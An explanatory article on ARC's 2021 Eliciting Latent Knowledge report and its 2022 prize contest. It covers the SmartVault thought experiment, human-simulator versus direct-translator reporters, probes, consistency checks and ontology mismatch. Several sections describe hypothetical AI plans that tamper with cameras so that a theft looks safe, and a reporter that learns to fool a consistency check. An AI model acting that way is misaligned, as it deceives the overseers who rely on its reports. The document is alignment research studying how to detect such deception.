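# Interpretability in the 2021 Eliciting Latent Knowledge Report and the 2022 Prize

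## The eliciting latent knowledge problem and the contest

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine learning model to report honestly what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organization that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, set out the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Researchers had discussed similar problems for about ten years, but the report gave a more precise account and described a series of possible training methods, with a way each could fail.

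An obvious alternative is to look inside the network and read off what it represents, as interpretability research aims to do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued that simple forms of this idea also fail in the worst case. In January 2022 it opened a contest for better ideas, with rules given in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Many entries relied on the model's internals.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imagined security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond in a building with many sensors and actuators. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they build an AI system to operate them.

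That system is built around a learned model called the predictor, which takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos by how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted rating. A person can follow some of these sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated, so raters can judge them only by the video.

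A plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that lets it go but feeds the camera a false picture both lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explanation for lay readers, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. This can go wrong even if the system has no wish to deceive anyone, because the search ranks plans by how the video looks, and the two plans look the same. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, had earlier sketched a less visible version, in which a plan changes some configuration files and opens a security hole that no human reviewer understands, and an outside attacker helps to exploit it.

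More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favored many independent sensors, but they did not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might get around any set of sensors, so the owners would have to keep adding new ones to protect the diamond from their own AI. Sending a person into the vault to check has the same weakness, since a powerful system could incapacitate that person and write the report itself. ARC wanted a way to ask the predictor what had happened.

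### What the predictor represents

The case for asking the predictor depends on its accuracy. Suppose a plan puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and a thief takes the diamond a minute later. A predictor that tracked only the diamond would wrongly forecast a video of an empty pedestal. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to compute something that differs when the screen is up. That information is in its activations, the numbers a network computes internally for a given input.

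A predictor that always forecast a safe diamond would get this video right too, without tracking anything, but it would be wrong about every clumsy theft. Christiano and colleagues proposed an informal test for knowledge that deals with such cases. It requires that some feature of the model's computation vary reliably with the fact in question, and that the model predict better because of that correlation. They had no formal definition of knowledge and relied on human judgment to decide whether a model knew something. This mattered little for the methods they were considering, because those methods failed in cases where it was hard to dispute what the model knew.

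To work out what a trained model might do with such information, ARC needed a concrete picture of the predictor's reasoning. It used a Bayes net, which is a diagram of the uncertain features of a situation. Each feature is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and every node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it (its parents). Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

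P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the rest. It can be very hard because it requires finding the hidden causes that best explain the observations. In ARC's test case, the predictor fixes the nodes for the action sequence and the first part of the video, infers the others, and outputs a probability distribution over the second part of the video. The human raters reason with their own Bayes net, which may have quite different nodes.

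As an invented example, if a person believes that one in ten attempted robberies succeeds, and that one in a hundred successful robberies includes camera tampering that leaves a perfect picture of the diamond, then on seeing the diamond in the video they put the chance of theft at 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.001), or about 1 in 900. They conclude that the diamond is there. But the predictor has computed what the action sequence does to the camera, and may put the chance of theft close to 1.

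### Two reporters with the same training score

ARC first proposed attaching a second output component, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in human language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

ARC wanted the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents about the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault," "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country." The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, sets the human node to the matching value, and uses that node to answer questions.

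ARC worried about a kind of reporter called the human simulator. It takes only the action sequence and the video, including the predicted part, from the predictor. It then simulates the inference a human would make from them and gives the resulting answer. With the numbers above, it would report that the diamond is safe.

The natural way to train a reporter is on easy cases. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can understand everything that happens, and its attempts at tampering are obvious. People label these cases, and the developers hope the reporter will then answer hard questions honestly. The table gives each reporter's answer to the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

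| Situation | In the training data? | Human's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind an obviously fake screen | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters agree on the first three rows, so they have the same loss, the number that measures error in training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, could produce either one. If a label were wrong, the human simulator would reproduce the mistake and have a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling mistakes aside because they thought developers had plausible ways to remove them from the training data, and that the problem was already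 hard without them.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC's research method is a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both parts. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker responds with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the humans reason in an imagined situation. The builder says which reporter the method should produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. If the builder can show that the test case is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise, the builder has to find another training method. Christiano and colleagues hoped to end with either a method that seemed sound in theory and was ready for experiments, or a test case that defeated every method they could think of.

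Training on easy questions failed in the first round, so the builder next puts a trusted person in charge of the vault. This operator tries to fool the other people watching, then labels the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets this training example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker responds with a better human simulator that checks for all hundred flaws. It matches the operator's labels but would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human understands.

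The builder can try to close that gap with AI assistants that teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues granted that such assistants might be honest, but objected that gradient descent may produce an accurate predictor far more efficiently than people and their assistants can reach the same understanding through argument and experiment. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. With limited resources, even well-assisted humans may therefore fail to understand something that the predictor represents, and a reporter can simulate those humans. ARC kept the name "human simulator" for this stronger reporter.

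### The limit on computation

That last counterexample depends on the budget in ARC's statement of the problem. ARC starts with an ordinary model trained on some task, which it calls the unaligned benchmark. A solution must supply a modified model that can also answer questions, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The modified model must run in about the same time as the original and perform the original task about as well. It also must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer.

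A reply in the discussion under *Prizes for ELK proposals* suggested that training the reporter might cost roughly 10% as much as training the predictor, so a method that doubled the reporter's cost would add only another 10% of the predictor's cost. Methods could not change how the predictor was trained. This ruled out, for example, forcing it to represent the world in human concepts, since that could remove the concepts that made it effective.

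The main reason for the limit is competition. If an honest system is much more expensive or much less capable than one without a reporter, some developers will build the one without. *My research methodology* therefore rejects any method that could turn out uncompetitive, just as it rejects any that could turn out badly misaligned. The discussion of the prize rules also raised a more practical reason. With unlimited computation, having people and AI assistants "do science" until they understand everything seems as if it could work, and the counterexamples to it become increasingly odd. ARC's side doubted that it would work even then, and guessed that allowing methods to be very slow would not make the worst case much easier.

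### Counterexamples and the worst case

A counterexample counts only if the breaker can argue that the model gave a plainly bad answer despite knowing better. The model must understand the question, and it is enough to show that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved. Its answer must be wrong about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The model must also know that the answer is wrong, and the clearest sign of this is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original makes a good counterexample, but one who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a robbery.

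The breaker has to show that the test case is possible, but not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues accepted that a real network would reason more messily than a Bayes net. But a Bayes net is a possible way to reason about some of the world some of the time, so under their rules a method must still work if the predictor happens to reason that way. For them, solving the problem in the worst case meant finding a method that works however training shapes the predictor.

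"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a strict worst-case standard because methods that work on human-level systems might break down soon afterward. Any method that relies on the AI being unable to outsmart people has this weakness, and the first clear warning might come too late to develop a replacement. The standard also made research faster, because a researcher can test many methods on paper, against very simple imagined predictors, in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

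The game's drawback is that it discards methods that might be good enough, since a method could fail on one contrived predictor but work on every network that anyone goes on to train. In *My research methodology*, Christiano answered that powerful networks will probably do a good deal of simple reasoning, such as logical deduction and Bayesian updating, among other things. He doubted that a method that could not handle simple reasoning would handle more complicated reasoning. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter. An ARC counterexample therefore shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but it does not show how the method would do on an actual language model.

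### Mechanistic interpretability in late 2021

In late 2021, some researchers were already approaching the problem experimentally through mechanistic interpretability, which examined trained networks to work out how they computed their outputs and which intermediate quantities they represented along the way. Christiano and colleagues cited work by Cammarata and colleagues as an example. They wrote that people who looked inside a large language model at that time could recognize some structures and computations, but also found a lot that they could not recognize. Nobody knew whether the rest consisted of familiar concepts not yet located or of something alien with no short explanation, or whether stronger models would be easier or harder to read. Interpretability researchers studied existing networks and aimed to extend their understanding as models improved, whereas ARC wanted a method that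 would work for any network. ARC mentioned mechanistic interpretability as one way ELK might prove easy in practice, and an appendix to its report compared the two approaches.

### The contest

The contest asked entrants to take the builder's role and specify a new training method. An entry did not have to solve ELK, but to win it had to handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need a new assumption to defeat it. ARC listed the features of these counterexamples, including tampering that no later action could reveal. An entry had to work when all of these features occurred together, or explain why they could not all occur together.

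Any proposal that cleared the bar would earn at least $5,000. The maximum of $50,000 was for a proposal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. The bar could rise during the contest, because ARC might post a popular idea in the comments with a counterexample that later entrants had to address. Four people received retroactive prizes for earlier proposals: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). Several of them had made suggestions that relied on extra sensors or on similarities between hidden and visible tampering, and ARC had already replied to these in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*.

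The Alignment Research Center told entrants it suspected that better data would not be enough and that they would probably need to "open up the black box" by making the training loss depend on the model's structure as well as its behavior. One way to do this is with a regularizer, a term added to the loss that penalizes some property of the reporter, such as its size or running time. Behavior alone is not enough because, if the two reporters give the same answers throughout training, no score based on those answers can favor the honest one. The score has to reflect how they arrive at their answers. ARC could imagine one kind of exception, a method that made the loss computationally difficult to game, probably by using the AI itself to check answers for consistency.

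A comment under *Prizes for ELK proposals* quotes the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s original plan to evaluate entries until the end of January. ARC later extended the deadline to February 10 and then to February 15. The first round covered entries received before January 14. ARC reported in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

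The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results* of March 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 maximum. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries. Some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC warned against reading too much into who had won, since it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It sorted about 90% of the entries into families and published the counterexamples it thought defeated them.

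## Reading a model's beliefs from its internals

In their appendix on mechanistic interpretability, Christiano and colleagues concluded that reading a network's knowledge directly poses much the same difficulty as training a reporter, because people need some way to choose the right reading of the network from many possible ones.

### A single diamond neuron

In the simplest case, the predictor has one neuron that is active exactly when the diamond is in the room. The SmartVault's owners could find that neuron and check it before approving a plan. Christiano and colleagues thought interpretability and training would both be fairly straightforward here. Researchers could go through the neurons by hand, or train a reporter with a penalty that makes it rely on very few of them.

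Even then, the neuron might stand for "a human thinks there is a diamond." Like the two reporters, this neuron and one for the diamond itself would match in every case that people can label correctly.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that researchers might distinguish a neuron that represents the diamond from one that represents what people will say about it by looking at each neuron's relationships to other neurons. In an invented example, one neuron feeds into the computation of how light reaches the camera, while another takes its input from the finished video forecast and feeds only into predictions of what people will say. The first neuron is more likely to represent the diamond.

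The Alignment Research Center (ARC) returned to the case of a single neuron in a later post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, where the neuron represents the model's belief about whether a person is in front of the camera. Researchers confirm that faces appear on camera when the neuron is on, and that the neuron tends to fire when they would expect someone to be there. ARC argued that a neuron that captures the model's belief would also distinguish a real person from a camera showing a picture of one. But a neuron for "people will think someone is there" could pass both checks on ordinary inputs, so the checks alone do not establish that the researchers have found the right neuron.

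ARC did not expect real networks to be this simple. A belief might instead correspond to a direction in the activations, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, or to some more complicated function of them. In ARC's view, researchers would still have to find that direction or function, whether they want to explain the model's behavior or read its beliefs.

### By hand, by probe and by search

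Researchers working by hand study which inputs activate a neuron, what the neuron connects to, and what changes when they switch it on or off. This is slow and relies on judgment, but it can show how the model computes and uses a belief.

A quicker method is to train a probe, a small model that learns to read a fact from another model's activations, usually from examples that people have labeled. In ARC's terms, a probe is a very simple reporter. A successful probe shows that the predictor's activations contain enough information to reproduce the labels, but not that the predictor uses this information. If the labels fit both "there is a diamond" and "a human thinks there is a diamond", they do not determine which one the probe learns to read.

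Some probes do without labels. Beth Barnes, in *Another list of theories of impact for interpretability* (April 2022), described a proposal of this kind by Collin Burns, who had not yet published it. For each question, the researcher writes two nearly identical texts, such as "Is the diamond in the room? Yes" and "Is the diamond in the room? No." Exactly one of them is true. The researcher runs the model on both and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

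cᵢ = z(xᵢ⁺) − z(xᵢ⁻)

Here xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the "yes" and "no" versions of question i, and z gives the model's activations on a text. The subtraction removes most of what the two texts share, such as their topic. An algorithm then groups the differences into two clusters, in the hope that one will contain the questions whose true answer is "yes" and the other those whose true answer is "no".

Barnes thought this approach had advantages over fine-tuning a model to be truthful, because it builds in useful constraints. The direction should cleanly divide questions the model can surely answer, even if the researcher cannot. Ambiguous claims should fall in the middle, and clearly right or extremely wrong claims at the ends. These constraints rule out many candidates, but perhaps not a direction for "a person would say this is true," since people would also accept only one answer in most pairs.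 Barnes added that more interpretability would help if it could establish that the model both computes the feature and uses it as a belief about truth, which is close to ARC's informal test for knowledge. However, a feature for what people believe is also useful in a language model, because it helps predict what they write.

An automated search for explanations needs a formal definition of an explanation and a procedure that checks whether a candidate meets it. The explanations it finds do not have to be readable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the example of explaining why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in the output of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. An explanation with as many parameters would be far too large for a person to understand, but a computer might be able to search for it while training the model. ARC noted that some explanations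 are much larger than the model they explain, as in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow very simple rules. It still thought it plausible that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, though it had no strong argument that this holds in the worst case.

### Choosing among interpretations

Christiano and colleagues thought the hard cases were those where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals. At worst, a description of where to find the diamond in the activations would be more complex than the whole predictor. When an interpretation can be that complex, researchers can easily find the structure they are looking for even if it isn't there. The interpretation could turn out to be the human simulator again, even if a researcher arrived at it by studying the network.

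Their case for treating interpretability and fine-tuning as nearly the same problem has four steps:

1. In the hard cases, many interpretations of the same activations agree with everything that people can check directly.
2. Something therefore has to select among them. This will probably involve consistency checks between interpretations of different parts of the model, along with judgments about which interpretation is less likely to have invented a concept from scratch.
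3. If researchers could state these checks and judgments in full, they would have a scoring rule. They could use it as the loss for training a reporter or as a recipe for automated interpretability, and either would be a plausible solution to ELK.
4. If they cannot state them, they do not know whether the methods that work on current models will work on more powerful ones.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that the two approaches are "extremely closely related," not that they are equivalent. Their argument shows that both need a way to select an interpretation, but not that an imperfect rule would do equally well in both. Gradient descent makes a huge number of small changes that lower the loss, so it may find any flaw in the rule that lets a bad reporter score well. A researcher working by hand considers far fewer hypotheses, and nothing pushes them toward the ones that exploit a flaw.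 But nobody can work through billions of parameters by hand, and an automated search, like training, favors whatever scores well under the rule, including hypotheses that exploit its flaws.

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (March 2022), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at the AI company Anthropic, reported a disagreement about whether to use interpretability tools during training. Nanda preferred to use them to audit a finished model and doubted that a tool could keep working once it was part of the training loss. If the tools were kept out of training, the model would get no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even one that deceives people perfectly in its outputs might be easy to catch from its internals. Others in Nanda's discussion group thought the tools would do more good during training, because only a sophisticated deceiver could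 game them and training might have to produce an unsophisticated one first. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sided with this group in the comments, but noted that developers could do both, using an ELK method during training and a mechanistic audit at the end.

Barnes suggested several ways to tell whether an interpretation is good, and these could form part of a selection rule. In an auditing game, one team puts bad behavior into a model and another tries to predict it from the internals. Researchers can also write code to replace part of a network, working only from a description of what that part does. Or they can give people labels for parts of an image model, tell them which detectors were active on an image, and see whether those people can classify the image correctly.

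None of these clearly solves the diamond problem. The auditing game has a known right answer, but only for behavior that people know how to put into a model. To write code for "the diamond is in the room," a person would need to know how to tell when it is, even after tampering they do not understand. If people had to predict the SmartVault's video from a single neuron, a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond" could be more useful than a neuron for the diamond itself, because human beliefs follow the video more closely.

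### Recognizing a correct interpretation

The weakest of the four steps may be the last, because people often recognize a correct answer without being able to say in advance what would make it correct. Christiano and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, imagining that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns it into a video of our lives. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules of the simulation without the code. With it, they could watch the simulation run and look for the parts that correspond to familiar objects. The true correspondence might "click into place" once they found it, and the whole process might take only a few years.

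If this is right, people could choose good interpretations without a written rule. They might also be able to turn their judgments into a loss for training a reporter, so the reply helps both approaches.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence for any Bayes net they might be given, not just suppose that people might recognize it. They did not expect to have time to carry out such a procedure, but they wanted to be convinced that a team of people could do so with enough time. Without such a description, a person with AI assistants would have a model that predicts very well but still not know how to use it to answer questions about diamonds.

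This reply is stronger against someone who wants a guarantee than against a researcher studying one particular network. The researcher may find an interpretation that explains so many separate observations that a coincidence is hard to believe. The risk of error is greater when an optimizer produces the candidate interpretations, because it may find one that is convincing but wrong. To rule that out, someone would have to say how a correct interpretation differs from a merely convincing one.

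### A check for strange correlations

Christiano and colleagues explored one possible approach, which is to examine a reporter's answers across many inputs. The human simulator considers each input separately, so its answers may each look reasonable but together can form a pattern that shows the reporter is a simulator.

Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Across some set of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2% of the time.

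Some of these inputs have an innocent-looking property, X. For example, the vault's actions might access one memory location repeatedly, which can corrupt nearby locations and is a first step toward corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this, so given X, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and about a 50% chance to the diamond looking safe. People can notice X but do not know that it matters, so their estimates stay at 1% and 2%.

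The human simulator takes the forecast video from the predictor, and the video shows a safe-looking diamond for half of the inputs with X. The simulator then reasons like a person, who would find tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations for that video. Over all inputs with X, it gives tampering a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and gives a safe diamond the same. It rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. The direct translator passes on the predictor's estimates.

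| Given X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6% | 0.5% |

The simulator's figure for both is far below the 6% that independence would give, while the direct translator's figure is what independence predicts. (If the person treats the two 1% events as independent, the simulator's figure comes out nearer 0.25%, which makes the gap slightly larger.)

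The two events might not actually be independent, since the vault may have the resources for only one of them. Even so, whenever the predictor gives the diamond a higher chance of looking safe than people do, the simulator produces a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator. When the predictor gives it a lower chance, most of the videos show a theft. Such a video rules out both tampering and a successful defense, so the simulator's answers make the two seem to occur together too often.

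To apply the check, developers run the predictor on many inputs and have the reporter answer four questions about each: whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. From the frequencies of the 16 possible combinations of answers, they can tell whether people over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X, and therefore which sign of correlation to penalize. An interpretability researcher could apply the same check to two directions labeled "tampering" and "the diamond is safe," since it uses only the readings.

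### How a reporter could pass the check

Christiano and colleagues outlined how a reporter trained against this penalty could learn to hide the pattern. The reporter starts with the human simulator's answers and looks for a property of the current input, along with two facts that the simulator would correlate suspiciously. It works out the direction of the correlation and adjusts its answers to push it the other way, while keeping them compatible with the video. It repeats this for enough sets of facts to lower its loss.

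In the example, 500 of 1,000 inputs with X show a safe-looking diamond. A reporter could answer "tampering" alone for 207 of these 500, "diamond safe" alone for another 207, and both for the remaining 86. Each answer then occurs for 293 of the 1,000 inputs, and if the two were independent, both would occur together for about 86. The suspicious correlation has disappeared, and every answer still fits its video. But the reporter answers "diamond safe" for 293 inputs, while the predictor estimates that the diamond is safe in about 10.

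A reporter of this kind could even score better than the direct translator by pushing the correlation past zero. Ideally, the direct translator would have the best possible score, but this is hard to arrange when people's understanding of the world contains systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this problem was fatal for consistency checks.

The researchers had hoped that cheating would at least require a lot of computation. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning two powerful provers separately than by questioning one, because each prover has to give answers consistent with the other's without knowing what the other was asked. If developers choose inputs at random, a dishonest reporter faces a similar problem, and answering honestly might take the least computation.

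Most of the computation needed to cheat depends only on the human's model of the world, which may be tiny compared with the predictor. The exception is finding out how people's expectations go wrong given X, which seems to require running the predictor on several inputs. But a smaller model might be enough even for this. If the human's Bayes net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal many of the human's errors, and the reporter could run it many times with less computation than direct translation requires.

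Christiano and colleagues suspected that there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought some other check might give direct translation a large advantage. They had only roughly sketched their cheating strategy, and said a careful evaluation would require specifying both the checks and the strategy precisely.

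### Uses in practice and the 2022 lists

ARC saw one other use for interpretability, besides the chance that it will make ELK easy in practice. Developers might avoid ELK for a time by training only weaker systems, on tasks that break down into pieces people can understand. Interpretability could then reduce the risk that one of these systems behaves well in training while pursuing another goal, and the systems could help solve alignment for stronger ones.

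ARC also said that if it were handed a powerful AI with very little preparation, it would train many reporters with different data and regularizers, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails is most likely to say what a human would say, so an alarming answer that no human would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This stops working if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing. ARC did not mention interpretability in this approach, but a reading made by inspecting the network could in principle serve as another reporter.

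The last of Nanda's 19 arguments for interpretability, credited to Tao Lin, is about ELK. Developers would find the shortest explanation of a model's behavior and use its length as a training loss. A reporter with a short explanation might be less likely to contain a simulation of a human, or people might be able to tell if it did. The argument came tenth in a discussion group's quick ratings, which Nanda warned readers not to take seriously.

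In the comments, one reader asked how this differs from preferring simple models. Another replied that a program compactly describes what it does but does not explain why. An explanation also need not get longer as running time grows, since someone can prove a fact about a loop without going through every repetition. The same exchange included the argument that a bad reporter should take longer to explain than a good one, because a good reporter finds the model's concept of the diamond and outputs it, while a bad one finds the concept and then does something more with it. This supports the proposal.

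A commenter objected that a reporter that imitates humans does not always need the concept. It needs only facts that help predict what people will believe, and after undetectable tampering the diamond's true location does not help. Nanda did not defend the proposal and replied that Lin was the better person to ask. A defender could answer that the imitator's success in training still needs an explanation, which has to include how the diamond affects the video and how the video affects the human's belief. Christiano and colleagues similarly hoped to compare the reasons why reporters give consistent answers, but they did not yet have a good account of what a reason is.

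## Why ARC held that a mismatch of concepts defeats simple interpretability

ARC expected interpretability to be hardest where a familiar concept, such as the location of a diamond, is a very complicated function of the predictor's activations. This could happen if there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor represents the world using different concepts from those of the people who question it. When ARC announced its report in *ARC's first technical report*, it named learning to map between the two sets of concepts as the core difficulty.

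The mismatch appears in the builder and breaker's game after the builder gives up on AI assistants that teach people new science. The builder then proposes imitative generalization, which searches directly for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people, with AI help, predict best. If that change adds a theory of transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, people could use the new net to label videos that would otherwise fool them. Christiano and colleagues reply that the best net might have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". Or it might keep those nodes but change what they mean, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

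Under the Alignment Research Center's contest rules, the human's net includes everything that people and their assistants can learn within the computing budget, so a mismatch is not necessarily a permanent limit on human understanding.

### Lower-level, higher-level and messy mismatches

The standard example is a predictor with lower-level concepts than ours. It might represent only atoms where people think of rigid bodies and fluids, or vibrating strings where people think in terms of today's particle physics. Christiano and colleagues found such cases useful for building simple examples but did not think them very likely. They also expected the mismatch to be relatively mild, because scientists could trace how the new structures make up the old ones, perhaps more efficiently than gradient descent could learn them. A suitable regularizer would also probably pick out the translation fairly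 easily.

A predictor could also have higher-level concepts than ours. It might forecast the distant future from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants. These principles would still have consequences for individuals, and the predictor should be good at forecasting what people say. But if its concepts are different enough from ours, training could find the human simulator instead of the real translation.

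ARC worried most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours, and people might not even recognize them as concepts. A network might mix rules of thumb about how to think with its beliefs about the world, or reason directly from correlations that have no hierarchy. Christiano and colleagues admitted that such mismatches are hard to describe because people have no language for them. The worst-case argument does not depend on whether real networks show these mismatches, which is a question for experiments.

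### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues used the older term "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK where the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human's. The main challenge in that case is to find the correspondence. ELK also covers more complicated predictors, such as one that trains a smaller model while making a prediction. ARC was unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

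The earliest account ARC knew of is de Blanc's (2011) *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc considered an agent whose goal refers to objects or states in its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it has to resolve this "ontological crisis" before it can plan. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of a program that has unlimited computing power and should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But if the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic and the program later discovers nuclear physics, it needs a way to find carbon atoms in its new model.

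Christiano and colleagues gave researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, much of the credit for recognizing the problem's importance. Christiano and colleagues posed a narrower version of the problem. They considered a predictor trained by gradient descent instead of an agent that revises its own model, and they required correct answers only in clear cases such as sensor tampering. Earlier writers often wanted a translation robust enough to judge plans that push the world into very unfamiliar states.

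De Blanc's proposed solution used bisimulation, which roughly means matching two models by how their states change. Let T be a translation from the AI's states to the human's. It should make no difference whether one translates a state and then moves forward a step in the human's model, or moves forward a step in the AI's model and then translates:

next_human(T(s)) = T(next_AI(s))

Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample, while noting that de Blanc had not claimed a worst-case solution. Suppose that in state s a thief has taken the diamond and the camera shows a false picture of it. T could translate s as "the diamond is safe." This wrong translation satisfies the equation because, in the human's model, a safe diamond stays where it is and keeps looking safe, and the tampered camera will keep showing the same thing.

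*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a set of notes from a week's work with Christiano before the ELK report, describes two stranger failures. The translation T could map every state to an empty world, which stays empty forever. Or it could represent the AI's whole world as data on a computer inside the human's world, and have that computer calculate each next state. In both cases the two models appear to match only because of how T translates the states.

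### The argument

ARC first argued that the complexity of direct translation has no obvious upper limit. For each human concept, the direct translator needs a function that computes it from the predictor's nodes. If the question is how many people are in a room and the predictor represents only low-level physics, this function may have to identify atoms from fields, then molecules, then rigid bodies, and finally people. Each added layer plausibly makes the function more complex. ARC conceded that this example is not very realistic and that layers cannot be added forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but thought that other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

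The complexity of the human simulator does not grow in this way. Specifying it requires the human's Bayes net, a procedure for inference in that net, and a way to extract the video from the predictor. If the predictor becomes large enough while the human's net stays the same, the translation for a single concept can be more complex than the human's entire model of the world.

The two reporters also give the same answers in training, so a search that favors simple or fast reporters will choose the human simulator whenever translation is more complex or slower. Christiano had described this possibility in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, before the ELK report. For an AI with no concept of a tree, the simplest way to answer might be to generate a video from its own model and then work out which states of the human's model could have produced it. This could be simpler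 than answering honestly even if the AI didn't need a model of people for anything else in its task.

The same preference can mislead someone who studies the network directly. A researcher might look for the simplest way to read "diamond," "robber" and "camera" from the activations, then check that the readings relate to each other as they should, for example that the pedestal is empty when the robber leaves with the diamond. The human simulator passes this check because it infers the value of every node in the human's own net, which already contains the expected relationships. The researcher finds the expected structure, but the reporter has constructed it from the forecast video, and the predictor's own record of the diamond affects the readings only through that video.

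This argument applies to methods that select an interpretation because it is simple or quick to compute. It does not rule out methods that choose on other grounds. It also does not show how often translation would be more complex or slower to compute.

### The Game of Life example

Christiano and colleagues made the argument more precise with an example in which the whole physical world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

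The predictor has learned the rules and tracks individual cells. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the observations so far, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. It then uses the remaining histories to predict future observations.

Humans in this world cannot see cells. They see only how many are alive in each large block of the grid, and they explain the changing counts in terms of objects. A moving difference of five in the counts, for instance, suggests an object of type D, which is what players of the Game of Life call a glider. The humans' theory has seven types of object:

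| Object | Live cells | Behavior | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
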